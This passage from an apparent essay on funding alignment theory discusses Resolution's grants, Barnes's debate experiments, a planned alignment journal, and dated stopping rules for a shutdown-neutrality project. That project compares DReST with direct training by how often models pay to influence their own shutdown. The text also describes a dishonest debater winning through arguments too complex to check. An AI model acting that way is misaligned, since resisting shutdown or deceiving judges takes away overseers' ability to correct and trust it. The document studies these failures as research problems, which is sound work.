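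The team should test each theorem on a small trained system as soon as possible. Geoffrey Irving told 80,000 Hours that he hopes Resolution can show AI companies, by a proof or a small experiment, that one training method overcomes a particular obstacle and another doesn't. Resolution would then ask the companies to try the better method on their own systems.

Experiments can also reveal what theorists should work on next. At OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes, who tested debate with human debaters and a judge who didn't know the answer. She fixed several flaws before she found one she couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could make an argument so complicated that neither debater could find its mistake. The honest one could only say that there was probably a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest one would ask where. Irving says it is easy to model this failure mathematically, but nobody has a good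 solution.

### Who can do this work now

Resolution has the most new money. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, granted it $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on Resolution's hiring and need for compute. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation, which suggests that other good proposals could also get money quickly.

By September 2026 Resolution also had an agent foundations team, which wants to help people ask more precise questions about how a superintelligence will behave after it has learned a great deal, modified itself and dealt with other agents. These questions overlap with most of the six problems, so a funder should find out what the team is doing before paying somebody else for the same work.

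Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, and it admits that it may compete with new groups for experienced researchers. A mathematician leaving academia reported in the LessWrong thread that Resolution's learning-theory team had stopped taking applications because it had too many. Other funders may therefore achieve more by paying for junior posts and supervisors' time.

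Theorists also need good reviewers. Soares complained in 2018 that no venue in AI would publish a paper whose main result was that its authors were less confused than before. *An Alignment Journal*, an announcement from the managing editors Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, describes a planned journal that would start with foundational research, including the theory of agents. The journal would pay its reviewers and publish their guide to each paper's contribution, weaknesses and suitable readers alongside the paper. Riedel and MacKinlay committed to continuing only if the community's feedback is positive and the editorial board still thinks the journal makes a useful difference.

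### Stopping rules for a shutdown project

Theorists who like their problem can always find a reason to continue, so a funder should agree on stopping rules with them before the money arrives. Each rule needs a date and a result that an outsider can observe. Suppose four people start work on shutdown in January 2027. Some of them study influence through users, and the others compare DReST with training a model directly not to resist shutdown. Reasonable funders might choose different thresholds, but the rules could look like this:

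| Date in 2027 | Result needed | If the team doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Two outsiders, given only the written definition, classify at least 16 of 20 new cases as the team does | Prove nothing more until the definition is better |
| 30 June | On new kinds of long tasks, models trained with DReST pay to influence shutdown at least 10 percentage points less often than directly trained ones | Stop work on DReST and publish the comparison |
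| 30 September | A theorem has changed an experiment, or an experiment has changed a definition | Stop paying for new proofs |
| 31 December | An AI company has run the tests on its own model, or named a result that would change its training | Write up the work and end the project |

Missing the June target could be good news, since companies might then be able to do without neutrality. The experiment must be large enough to show whether the target was met. If both kinds of model pay about half the time, testing each on 50 tasks would give the difference between them a standard error of 10 points, as large as the target. With 500 tasks each, the error falls to about 3 points.

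The team should also stop its planned work early if AI companies begin to rely on AI for alignment research. It should then focus on giving those systems its definitions, test cases and list of failures.

If MIRI had required interest from AI companies to continue its work on agent foundations, it might have ended that work in 2018, six years before it parted with the team. By 2018 the team had produced logical inductors and reflective oracles.

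Strict rules can also end a project just before it succeeds. A reader of MIRI's January 2024 announcement argued that conceptual progress often looks like odd behavior to outsiders until the finished work suddenly makes sense to everyone, citing Newton, Darwin and Einstein. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good project has an 80% chance of passing each of the four checks and a bad one has a 30% chance. Only 41% of good projects would pass all four, along with 1% of bad ones. If every project had two independent attempts at each check, those figures would rise to 85% and 7%.

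If ten out of 100 projects are good, second attempts would save about four good ones and let through about five additional bad ones. That seems worthwhile if a second attempt takes a month or two. A six-month extension is harder to justify when hand-over may be a year away.

A funder should also plan for how the project will end. MIRI considered keeping its agent foundations team as a separate group under its sponsorship but decided against it. A commenter who was helping the researchers find a new sponsor said they hadn't yet agreed on a leadership structure or an agenda. A funder could set aside three months' pay at the start and release it when the project ends, on condition that the team uses the time to publish its definitions and explain why it stopped.
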